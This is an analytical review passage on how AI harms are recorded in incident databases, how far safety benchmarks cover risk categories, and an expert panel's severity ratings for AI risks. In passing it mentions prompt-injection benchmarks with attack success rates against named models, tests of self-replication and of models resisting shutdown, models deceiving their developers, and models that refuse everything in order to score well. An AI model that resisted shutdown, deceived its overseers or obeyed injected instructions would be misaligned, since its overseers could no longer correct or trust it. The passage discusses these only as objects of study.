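The causal codes differ too. AI systems are the main cause of 71% of the 988 incidents, compared with 42% of repository entries. This is partly because news reports describe particular events, so coders rarely need the answer "Other". Excluding entries coded "Other" raises AI's share of the entries to just over half, still well below 71%. Among cases with clear timing, 17% of entries but only 2% of incidents arise before deployment, perhaps because journalists rarely see what goes wrong inside a laboratory.

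Rao and colleagues also examined what developers say about their own models. They collected 461,181 model cards, the documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and most of those sections were unfilled templates. Where developers did describe risks, 44% of the mentions concerned discrimination and toxicity, and 37% concerned system safety. Malicious use made up 4% of mentions, compared with 22% of incidents. Developers seem to write mainly about faults they can find by testing a model, which are of little use for predicting what a stranger might do with it.

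### Trends from 2021 to 2025

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports several changes in the incidents between 2021 and 2025:

- Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a larger share each year.
- The share attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell.
- The shares caused intentionally, and by humans instead of AI systems, rose each year.
- Reports involving image, voice or video generators increased dramatically after 2022 and now make up about half the total.

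These four developments are probably connected. A scam that uses a fake video of a celebrity is a fraud that a person commits intentionally with a video generator, so each new report of one raises three of the shares and lowers the share for robustness.

In an earlier version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative attributed 35% of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57% of those from 2025. Fraud and manipulation accounted for 329 of the 426 malicious incidents. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that incidents involving malicious actors have risen eightfold since 2022. Before 2023, self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in incident reports. Since then, deepfake video has appeared more often than all three combined.

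The share for robustness could have fallen without AI systems failing less often. Suppose 60 of the 100 incidents in one year are robustness failures. If the total grows by 50% a year, roughly the rate Booth gives for 2022 to 2024, there will be 225 incidents two years later, and the same 60 failures would be only 27% of the total.

The trend for misinformation is less clear. An earlier list of findings from the MIT AI Risk Initiative included a rising share of false or misleading information since 2022. The current list omits this finding, and Booth reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation decreased in 2025. The trend may have reversed, or the classifications may have changed.

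### How harms drop out of the record

Neither the incident shares nor the repository shares measure how often harm occurs. The repository's shares depend on what authors choose to discuss and how finely they divide it. The incident shares depend on which events become public. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an event must pass before it appears in a database. The hospital chatbot that gives a wrong dose for a child would have to pass all of them:

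1. Detection: someone notices that the child has been harmed.
2. Attribution: staff recognise that the chatbot contributed, and do not simply blame the nurse.
3. Recording: someone writes this down and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it, such as a journalist or a lawyer.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the event meets the database's definition of an incident.

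Losses at these stages compound. If 90% of one kind of harm gets through each stage, about 53% reaches the database. If only half of another kind gets through each stage, less than 2% reaches it. Two equally common harms could therefore differ more than thirtyfold in the number of recorded incidents.

The press is more likely to report sudden, unusual events with an identifiable victim, particularly in English-speaking countries. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a fatal self-driving car crash, which a regulator investigates and newspapers cover. They contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No applicant has the money to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without the harm ever entering a database.

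People may never find out that they have lost their privacy, for example when a model correctly infers someone's religion and an advertiser uses the result. Rao and colleagues found that leaks and other compromises of privacy make up 7% of incidents and 6% of entries in the repository. The privacy and security domain as a whole has a smaller share of incidents than of entries because attacks on AI systems make up 6% of entries but only 1% of incidents. The 7% figure covers only visible cases, so it doesn't show how many people have lost privacy without noticing.

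Slow structural effects are hard to divide into incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year. A gradual decline in job quality, for example, has no single date, and a journalist may describe it as a trend. Paeth and colleagues do include some harms to society, such as YouTube allegedly recommending election fraud content disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. They consider these among the hardest incidents to analyse, because it may be unclear whether any individual was harmed. Even when the victims are known, a database can count a large harm as one incident, as happened with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which affected many families and led the government to resign.

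Other risks have not happened yet. An engineered pandemic would appear in the incident database only after it had begun, so we can infer little about its likelihood from its absence. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) describe the mismatch between forward-looking risk categories and records of past events as an unsolved problem. Near misses could give some warning, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI, unlike more mature high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for monitoring them.

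Reporting habits also change over time. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny. New laws may not make the public record much more complete. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report certain serious events to authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement in either to publish the reports.

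### Separating harm from use

Even perfect reporting would not show whether AI systems were becoming more dangerous, because people are also using them more. The number of reports can be written as a simple product:

reports = amount of use × harm per use × chance that a harm is reported

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the first two factors for conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They combined OpenAI's published figures on these conversations and on the quality of ChatGPT's answers with estimates of how many people used each company's chatbot.

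| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a response | 60% | 33% |
| Matching incidents in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |

On these estimates, incidents rose sixfold because people had many more conversations with chatbots, even though each conversation was less likely to go badly. The total harm may therefore have grown while the technology improved.

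The estimates are rough because they assume that OpenAI's figures apply to every chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the high-profile cases. After allowing for some uncertainty in the numbers, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell, a 10% probability that harm per conversation rose, and a 32% probability that the change was too small or unclear to classify.

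### A second source of incidents

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues examined it. It had more than six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, but had not necessarily found six times as much harm. The monitor takes groups of related articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. It processes news in four-day windows, so it may count a court case reported months after an accident as a second incident. The AI Incident Database's human editors are better able to combine such reports, but they rely on people to submit them.

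Counting every search match would overstate the number of individual cases involving chatbots and self-harm. A search of US reports in the OECD monitor found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database had 12 matches for 2025, of which six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests and three were broader stories about many users.

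Both sources showed an increase in reports, but their agreement is weak confirmation because both rely mainly on news and probably share many articles. A source that does not depend on journalists would be a better check, such as the reports that US regulators require companies to file on certain crashes involving automated vehicles.

### What a mismatch can justify

Malicious use and misinformation make up a larger share of incidents than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues call a blind spot among experts. They call the experts forward-looking on socioeconomic harms, which make up a larger share of the literature. Both interpretations are plausible, but the percentages cannot establish either. Researchers might write less about fraud because they have overlooked it, or because one entry on fraud can cover hundreds of similar scams. They might write more about inequality because they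 anticipate it, or because they overestimate it.

A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not by itself justify moving money or staff from one risk to another. A government that cut its work on employment because socioeconomic harms have a ratio of 0.2 might just be reacting to what the news tends to cover. It could learn more from payroll records and surveys of working conditions, which can reveal gradual changes that never become incidents.

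Fraud deserves investigation because reports of it have risen quickly, but even here the evidence is thin. Mengesha and colleagues tried to determine whether deepfake scams were becoming more harmful relative to people's exposure to them, and concluded that the available data were insufficient. They could classify voice-cloning fraud only by using a weak proxy for the number of people criminals had targeted.

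They recommend starting with a narrow question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. For example, an investigator could ask how many bank customers who receive a call from a cloned voice lose money in a year. To answer that, banks would have to record how the criminals made contact, and surveys would be needed to find out how many people received such a call and did not pay.

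## Checking which risks safety benchmarks test

Incident records document harm only after it has happened. Developers try to find problems earlier by running safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring the model's responses. A benchmark might contain 500 requests for help with crimes and score each model by the share it refuses.

An audit of benchmarks works much like the coding of a framework:

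1. Choose a risk taxonomy.
2. Decide which category or categories each question tests. (Some audits classify whole benchmarks instead.)
3. Count the questions in each category.
4. Look for categories with few questions or none.

### A prompt that fits two categories

*AIR-Bench 2024* describes a prompt in which a model acts as a bank's assistant and has to decide whether a client is eligible to borrow $50,000. The client has a credit score of 720, an income of $75,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of 30%. The paper classifies this prompt under automated decision-making, but it could also go under another of the paper's categories, advice in heavily regulated industries, which includes financial advice.

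Suppose a benchmark has ten prompts like this one. An auditor who allows only one category per prompt would count ten for automated decision-making and none for regulated advice, so the benchmark would seem not to test regulated advice. Allowing both categories would give ten for each, or 20 labels in total. Either rule is defensible, but readers need to know which one the auditor used.

The scoring rule is a better guide to what a prompt tests than its topic. *AIR-Bench 2024* gives a model 1 for refusing, 0.5 for an ambiguous answer and 0 for helping, even if it adds a warning. The loan prompt therefore measures whether a model declines to make the decision. It can't reveal unfair discrimination, even though banks can discriminate when they lend, because it covers only one applicant. To test for discrimination, a researcher would have to submit the same finances under different names and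 compare the decisions.

### What the main audits found

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) is the largest audit. It classifies benchmark questions by the 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies listed in the code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act. The team chose five commonly used benchmarks from the public documents of five large developers, then added a newer one. The six contain 194,955 questions. Experts labelled a sample of 597, and the team compared three language models' labels with theirs. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, so the team used it to classify the full set. A question could have several labels.

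| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Collusion with other AI systems | 0 |
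| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

Coverage depends on how many questions a category needs before it counts as covered. If one is enough, the six benchmarks cover 17 of the 22 categories, or 77%. Coverage falls to 55% if the minimum is 100 questions, and to 27% if it is 1,000.

The zeros are believable, but they reflect the choice of benchmarks more than the state of safety testing in general. Nearly 60% of the questions come from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects that isn't designed to check whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The six benchmarks also leave out SecureBio, a biosecurity test that the team's survey found OpenAI and Anthropic had used. The kappa figures are weak evidence that questions in rare categories were classified reliably. The whole collection has only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities,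 so the sample of 597 probably contained none.

A collection of benchmarks for AI agents, which can use tools and take actions, gives a very different picture. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. Six focus on autonomy and control. One of these, RepliBench, has 86 tasks on self-replication, and another ran more than 100,000 trials of whether models resist being shut down. Nine focus on multi-agent risks, more than on any other subject, although only 7% of the frameworks in the MIT repository mention them. The comparison favours multi-agent risks because the collection covers only agents, but it shows that researchers can build tests for a risk before most frameworks list it.

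Robustness is the only one of Li and colleagues' ten risk categories that no benchmark takes as its main subject, though seven cover it partly. Prandi and colleagues found over 36,000 questions on "reliability", but this is another case of similar names for different things. Their model counted ordinary difficult questions as tests of reliability, while Li and colleagues wanted benchmarks that check whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rewords a task, or whether an early mistake spreads through a long plan.

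The first author assigned the categories in this audit. Three language models then reviewed them and suggested no change to 99.1%. Li and colleagues warn that this figure overstates reliability, because the models were given the existing categories, which may have biased them toward agreement.

*A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) maps 119,561 prompts for image generators, drawn from eight datasets, to the 16 second-level categories of *AIR 2024*, plus "benign" and "harmful other". A language model chose the labels, and people checked 1,316 of them. About 49% of the prompts concerned sexual content, and no other kind of harm exceeded 8%. Much of that imbalance comes from one dataset of 55,993 sexually explicit prompts, 47% of the total.

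Bavalatti and colleagues also compared the new labels with the dataset creators' labels and found widespread disagreement. For instance, the model moved many prompts from "criminal activity" to "economic harm". A fraud prompt could reasonably go in either category, so some apparent gaps may just be differences in labelling.

An audit can also work without a taxonomy. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, used software to group the prompts from five benchmarks by similarity of meaning. They identified six main kinds of harm, with one benchmark concentrating on privacy and another on self-harm. This method avoids forcing prompts into predefined categories, but it can't reveal a risk that all five benchmarks omit, because there would be no prompts about it to group.

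### Benchmarks built from a taxonomy

Another way to avoid gaps is to start with the categories and write questions for each. *AIR-Bench 2024* first checked three earlier benchmarks against the 45 third-level categories of *AIR 2024*. HarmBench covered 12, HEx-PHI covered 23, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight public benchmarks, covered 32. None of the three tested automated decision-making or unfair market practices.

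The team then wrote 5,694 prompts covering all 314 of the narrowest categories. Language models drafted five to ten basic prompts per category, and people edited them. The team also rewrote prompts in uncommon dialects or with appeals to an authority, such as "numerous cybersecurity experts". The total is exactly three times 1,898, which suggests about six basic prompts per category, each in three forms. Every category therefore has some prompts, but too few to give it a precise score.

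GPT-4o scored the answers using separate instructions for each category, and its scores agreed closely with those of human raters (kappa of 0.86). Refusal rates across 22 models ranged from 15% for DBRX Instruct to 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet. Even Anthropic's models refused fewer than 20% of requests for advice in regulated industries.

A benchmark built from a taxonomy covers all of that taxonomy by design, but it can miss risks that the taxonomy leaves out. *AIR 2024* covers only 11 of the 24 subdomains in the MIT repository's Domain Taxonomy, so a benchmark that tests every *AIR 2024* category would probably still miss more than half of those subdomains.

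The model scores in *AIR-Bench 2024* are now out of date, but researchers still use its categories. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses 18 of the 45, including "disempowering workers", which comes from the revoked US executive order. *AIR-Bench 2024* describes plans to update the taxonomy regularly as rules change.

MLCommons, a non-profit that develops industry benchmarks, built AILuminate with the AI Verify Foundation. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0. It tests general-purpose chatbots on 12 hazards:

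- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm
- intellectual property, privacy and defamation
- hate, sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law

AILuminate has a practice set of prompts and a hidden set, so developers can't train their models on the real test. A group of specialised language models judges the answers, and people check a small percentage. Each system gets an overall grade on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent, and a grade for each hazard.

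Version 1.0 uses only English text and gives the chatbot one prompt at a time, so it misses harms that develop over a long conversation. MLCommons planned to add French, Chinese and Hindi. The 12 hazards do not include misalignment or bias, although 63% of the frameworks in the MIT repository mention unfair discrimination. MLCommons lists bias as a possible addition. A grade of Excellent therefore means that a chatbot handles requests involving these 12 hazards well, and Ghosh and colleagues caution that no test can guarantee safety.

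The makers of version 0.5 had already listed ways its results could give users false confidence. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked to fix these problems for version 1.0. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) is based on the version 0.5 list and applies it to other benchmarks.

Newer benchmarks still start from new taxonomies. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) criticises existing coverage as fragmented and introduces its own hierarchy of risks. The new hierarchy may fill some gaps, but it also gives auditors another set of categories to reconcile.

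### Why many questions may measure little

Hallucination has more questions than any other category in *Bench-2-CoP*, but MMLU supplies over 80% of them. The model that classified the questions treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, although a model can answer wrongly without inventing anything. TruthfulQA supplies only about 740 hallucination questions, but they are designed to tempt models into repeating falsehoods, so they are better evidence that benchmarks test this risk.

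Prandi and colleagues count 813 questions under misalignment, but acknowledge that most of these test knowledge of ethical theories. A model could explain these theories well and still deceive its developers. The same 813 questions make up 96% of the 844 that the team counts towards loss of control, so even its figure of 0.4% coverage overstates how much the benchmarks test that risk.

Some labels look wrong. In Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by experts, the model labelled 1,852 questions as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, 1,852 as testing hallucination and 1,855 as testing reliability. It probably gave largely the same questions all three labels. If so, most of the apparent testing for harmful use comes from the way the model assigns labels.

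Prandi and colleagues report 88% coverage for harmful manipulation. But they calculate this by adding the counts for hallucination, bias and three other categories, so a question with two of those labels counts twice.

Even tests built to measure the same risk can give opposite results. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks, two of which, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 100% of the attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent. A company that ran only one of these tests could conclude that its agent was either fully protected against prompt injection or not protected at all, depending on which test it chose.

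Li and colleagues believe the 100% scores are real because the results were similar across AgentDojo's settings, such as banking and travel. But a consistent scoring error would produce the same pattern, so someone should check the transcripts. Li and colleagues also found almost no agreement between the four benchmarks' rankings (0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings). Ten of the 11 models in that calculation tied at zero on InjecAgent, which makes this evidence weaker than it appears.

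Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates and 68% use single, isolated exchanges. They describe a benchmark score as a proxy for a proxy, because the score summarizes a model's answers to a set of prompts, and those prompts stand in for a real-world danger. A model's toxicity score could therefore halve without halving the harm to its users.

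One weakness of refusal rates is that a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Li and colleagues found that 24 of their 40 benchmarks measure only safety, not whether the agent is useful. In the hospital example, a chatbot that refuses every question about medicines would do very well on such a test, but the nurses would stop using it. A test with a thousand questions about adult doses also wouldn't reveal that a chatbot gets children's doses wrong.

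### Risks that a model test cannot measure

Some categories are empty because no prompt could test for those risks. Reuel and colleagues separate properties that researchers can evaluate before deployment, such as a tendency to leak personal data, from effects on people and society, such as inequality and the concentration of authority. These effects depend on how people use the system. One company might give a chatbot to junior staff and raise their pay because they get more done, while another might use the same chatbot to replace its junior staff. The model is identical in both cases, so testing it can't distinguish them.

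Competitive dynamics is even harder to test by questioning a model. A researcher studying whether rivalry makes developers cut corners would need release dates, records of how long safety testing lasted, and interviews with staff.

Environmental harm can be measured using data on electricity and water use rather than prompts. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that some computing providers won't disclose a data centre's zip code, which makes it hard to work out the effect of the centre's electricity use.

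All six subdomains under socioeconomic and environmental harms in the Domain Taxonomy have this problem to some degree. If no model test can cover them, a set of benchmarks can cover at most 18 of the 24 subdomains, or 75%. An auditor should mark these six as unsuitable for model tests instead of reporting them as gaps that benchmark writers overlooked. Model tests can still supply part of the evidence. For example, a test of which office tasks a model can do would help an economist study its effect on jobs.

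Galdon Clavell and colleagues similarly criticize *AIR-Bench 2024* for testing models when many legal duties concern a whole system in the setting where it is used. For example, a hospital using a chatbot needs to know whether its nurses notice wrong doses, which depends on their training and workload as well as on the chatbot.

### Other kinds of evaluation

A risk that no benchmark covers may still have been tested in other ways. In red-teaming, people or programs search for new ways to make a system fail instead of working through a fixed list. By contrast, 81% of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed test only risks and triggers that their makers had defined in advance. Studies with human participants can measure overreliance, for instance by giving people wrong answers from a chatbot and recording how many they accept.

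Prandi and colleagues recognise that companies commission confidential tests from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, but argue that these tests don't close the gap because they aren't part of a standard public record. This is a fair point about accountability, since outsiders can't check unpublished results. It doesn't support their suggestion that developers are "flying blind" about dangerous capabilities, because a developer may know the results of confidential tests.

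Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers state which risks they leave out. Only 34% of the benchmarks in their review do this. Auditors could add what other evidence exists for each empty category. The entry for self-replication would list RepliBench, while the entry for overreliance might list studies of users and the one for competitive dynamics might list interviews and company records. A category would then count as untested only if there were no evidence of any kind for it.

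No published audit appears to have mapped benchmark questions to the MIT Domain Taxonomy. The closest is *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025), which identifies the risks that OpenAI's safety policy prioritizes for evaluation and maps them to the 24 subdomains. This approach can cover red-teaming and other methods as well as benchmarks, but it records what a company says it will evaluate, so an auditor would still need the test reports to find out what the company evaluated.

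## Adding likelihood and severity to the catalogue

Coverage tables weight every category equally, and the MIT repository does the same with its entries. An entry on profanity takes up one row, as does an entry on engineered pandemics, so counting rows cannot show which risk deserves more money or attention.

Suppose a catalogue has ten entries for different kinds of offensive output, each with an expected cost of $1 million a year, and one entry for attacks on the power grid, which have a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. A ranking by number of entries would put offensive output first, even though the expected cost of grid attacks is $100 million a year, ten times the total for offensive output.

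Slattery and colleagues left severity and probability for future work. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) estimated both for the 24 subdomains by asking 272 experts. The experts did not rate the 1,725 individual entries, so very different risks in the same subdomain, such as a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone hacker with a chatbot, share a score.

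### How the panel worked

The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the rest of the group answered and why, and can then revise their answers. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with a famous colleague. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all of them.

The team invited 826 people directly or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of them took part. Others joined through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. Panel members came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. About 69% worked at universities or other research organisations, 5% in government and 4% at companies developing the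 most advanced AI. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but the team says the bank did not influence the data or analysis.

The panel's views are not independent of the published frameworks. Many of the study's 188 authors also served as experts, and the authors include Gipiškis and McLean, whose work is in the MIT repository.

### From 100 points to one number

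The experts considered two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new AI-specific measures. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team kept this description short to avoid anchoring experts on particular figures, but acknowledges that different experts may have imagined different policies.

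For each risk and scenario, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was between 2025 and 2030. The full scale, published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, covers ten areas of harm. Three of them are:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
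| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains how to turn the points into a single score. Suppose an expert gives 20 points to negligible harm, 30 to minor, 30 to substantial, 15 to severe and 5 to catastrophic:

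expected severity = (0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

This score treats the levels as evenly spaced, although the financial losses grow at least a hundredfold from each level to the next. If we take the smallest loss at each level and count negligible harm as zero, the expected loss from the same 100 points is about $5 billion. The five points for catastrophe account for 10% of the severity score but more than 99% of the expected loss.

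Very different risks can also have the same score. A risk gets an expected severity of 3 whether an expert puts all 100 points on substantial harm or splits them evenly between negligible harm and catastrophe, but an insurer worried about bankruptcy would treat the two cases differently.

### How the ranking changes

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment. The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity, then two others that rank high on the chance of catastrophe. The business-as-usual figure for environmental harm and the mitigated figure for false information come from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break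 society before 2030*.

| Risk | Experts | Expected severity | Catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
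| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% |
| Misalignment | 125 | Below 3.44 | About 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | Below 3.44 | 17% | 12% |

The top five risks by expected severity are within 0.05 points of each other. They differ more in their chance of catastrophe, where false information ranks below misalignment, environmental harm and governance failure (14%). With mitigations, environmental harm rises to joint first, although it is not among the top five by expected severity. Competitive dynamics, which ties for first on expected severity, falls from 16.6% to 7%.

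The team also asked every expert to choose three top concerns from the full list. About 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 24% power centralisation, and 22% disinformation and influence. Competitive dynamics did not make the top five. Overreliance came eighth, although it ranked 20th by expected severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have weighed concerns that the severity scale does not measure, or reacted to well-publicised risks outside their own fields.

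Readers can re-sort the results with the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View*, which ranks risks by expected severity or by the share of points at any one level. Small differences in rank mean little because the 95% intervals overlap widely. Even the intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap slightly. The five risks that stay above 10% with mitigations exceed it by only one or two percentage points, so a modest change in the panel could move some of them below 10%.

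It is also hard to tell how much mitigation would help. Expected severity fell for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, and the chance of catastrophe fell most for risks that started high. The experts may consider those risks easier to reduce, or the scores may have had more room to fall. One panellist noticed that the average shift for overreliance was about five percentage points and wondered how much of it came from people favouring round numbers.

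### What counts as a catastrophe

The most quoted results depend on a threshold that combines very different outcomes. A risk counts as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people or causes $100 billion in financial losses. Treating these as equal values a life at $100,000, far below the millions of dollars that US regulators use. A loss of $100 billion is also only about 0.1% of the world's annual output.

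Several experts pointed out that AI could easily cross the financial threshold. One wrote that AI-enabled scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion over the five years. Another calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic on this scale, even if society as a whole flourished.

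The instructions make high scores even more likely, because experts had to use the highest level that a risk might reach in any of the ten areas of harm. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is therefore the chance of a catastrophe of any kind. The chance of a million deaths could be much lower, but the published averages do not separate the two.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say they needed a common scale to compare 24 risks and adapted the best one they could find, drawing on work by CSET and Mylius. After testing it with six experts, they raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks had already passed the lower figure. They didn't raise the top of the severe level to match, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fall into any level. They also concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in seriousness to 100 million deaths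 than to one million, and recommend a separate study to agree on a better scale.

The threshold also weakens a comparison with other industries. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. As examples, Saeri and colleagues cite guidelines for dams, where the main concern is loss of life. A 10% chance of losing $100 billion across the world economy might be tolerable, even though the same chance of killing a million people plainly would not be.

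AI welfare doesn't fit the scale because none of the ten areas covers harm to AI systems. The team told experts to adapt the column on human rights, but many found this difficult. One expert put the chance that the risk amounts to nothing at more than 99.999%, but warned that the remaining possibility could involve more suffering than all factory farming. The team leaves AI welfare out of its main figures and cautions against taking the low ratings to mean it is unimportant. However, the claim that all 24 risks keep at least a 5% chance of catastrophe with mitigations still includes AI welfare.

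### Harm compared with what?

The question asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a risk, but didn't specify what would have happened without AI. Slattery (2026) announced the results on the Effective Altruism Forum in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, and a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. He suggested that if they hardly changed, AI might not have increased the risks, but only become associated with them as people use it in more activities.

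An expert on the panel described a similar problem in medicine. Doctors use a statistical formula to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain groups, so patients in those groups are less likely to receive transplants and more likely to die waiting. But the alternative may be an expensive blood test that their insurance does not cover, so having no formula might cause more deaths than the formula's errors do.

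Experts who count every harm involving AI will give higher ratings than those who count only the harm AI adds, and we can't tell from the study how many did each. It would be better to ask experts for the expected number of deaths with and without AI, or with and without a particular use of it, because that comparison is more useful to a government deciding on restrictions.

### Overlapping risks

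The 18 risks are not independent, so their probabilities cannot simply be combined into one overall figure. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they all described the same few disasters, the overall chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. In MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against combining the figures for this reason.

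Some of the overlap comes from the Domain Taxonomy. Saeri and colleagues recognise that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs in two of its categories, one for dangerous capabilities and one for weapons and cyberattacks. They write in their supplement that they chose the taxonomy partly because its categories were designed to be mutually exclusive, but its creators acknowledge that the categories overlap.

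Other risks overlap because they cause one another. Slattery told Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, that competitive dynamics is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". The panel had no common rule for rating such risks. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to other harms, including unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low rating because other categories already cover its effects. Both approaches are reasonable, but averages that mix them are hard to interpret.

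The experts' comments also show double counting in practice. An expert rating competitive dynamics cited the suicide of a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT, and argued that competition encourages companies to build chatbots that keep users engaged. An expert rating loss of human agency cited suicides linked to people's reliance on AI for emotional support. The same deaths could therefore raise the severity ratings of two risks.

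### Who rated which risks

Experts rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise, and saw the whole list only when choosing their top concerns. Limiting the ratings to claimed expertise should improve their quality, but it makes comparisons between risks less reliable because a different group rated each one. Environmental harm was rated by 34 people and lack of transparency by 163. If environmental specialists are generally more pessimistic than transparency specialists, environmental harm will look more severe than lack of transparency even if it isn't.

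The experts also judged their own expertise generously, each claiming expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks on average. The entry requirements concerned AI risk in general, so someone who had published only on privacy could still rate the risk from weapons. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about the risks they study, and that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than those who don't.

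Most experts rated several risks, so researchers could correct for some of this by comparing how the same person rated environmental harm and lack of transparency. That would remove the effect of the person's general pessimism. The data are public, so outsiders could do it too.

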